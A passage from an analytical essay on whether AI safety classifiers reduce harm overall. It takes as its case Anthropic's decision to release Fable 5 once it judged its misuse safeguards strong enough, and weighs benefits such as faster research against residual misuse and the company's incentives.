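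A company could get a much better answer by randomly assigning teams to auto mode or manual approval for a few months. It would need to count all serious harm, not just harm in flagged sessions, and record the kinds of work each team gave its agents.

### A release that depended on safeguards

A layer can also increase exposure when its developer decides that it makes a model safe enough to release. Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview, its first model of this class, until it had safeguards "strong enough to reliably prevent misuse", and released Fable 5 once it judged that it had them. The classifiers made each request safer, but they were also the reason the public had access to such a model.

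In early testing, the payments company Stripe used Fable to make a change across 50 million lines of code in a day. Stripe said the work would have taken a team more than two months by hand. Mythos 5 designed proteins for 14 possible drug targets and produced strong candidates for nine. Anthropic wanted many more people to have such abilities, although Fable's biology filter kept drug design largely out of the public's reach at launch.

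Whether the classifiers reduced harm depends on what Anthropic would have done without them. If it would have released the model anyway, the classifiers clearly reduced harm. If it would have kept the model restricted, members of the public could not have misused it through Anthropic's service, so their exposure would have been zero. In that case, any miss rate above zero adds some harm, and the break-even formula leaves no margin for misses.

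The release could still be right, because reducing harm is not the only goal. Faster medical research and software repairs might be worth a small increase in misuse, and some of that work could prevent harm elsewhere. If another company were about to release an equally capable model with weaker safeguards, keeping Fable restricted might achieve little. But the risk does not always fall on the people who benefit, since a hospital that has never used Fable could lose its records in a cyberattack.

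Exposure can grow in this way even when everyone understands the safeguards correctly. In the launch post, Anthropic describes Fable as a model it has "made safe for general use", but also acknowledges that some jailbreaks will probably remain. A reader who sees only the first statement may well overestimate the protection, while Anthropic took the remaining risk into account in its own decision.

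Making the release conditional also gave Anthropic a strong commercial incentive to build better classifiers, which it might otherwise have put off. It had the same incentive to conclude that the classifiers were good enough.
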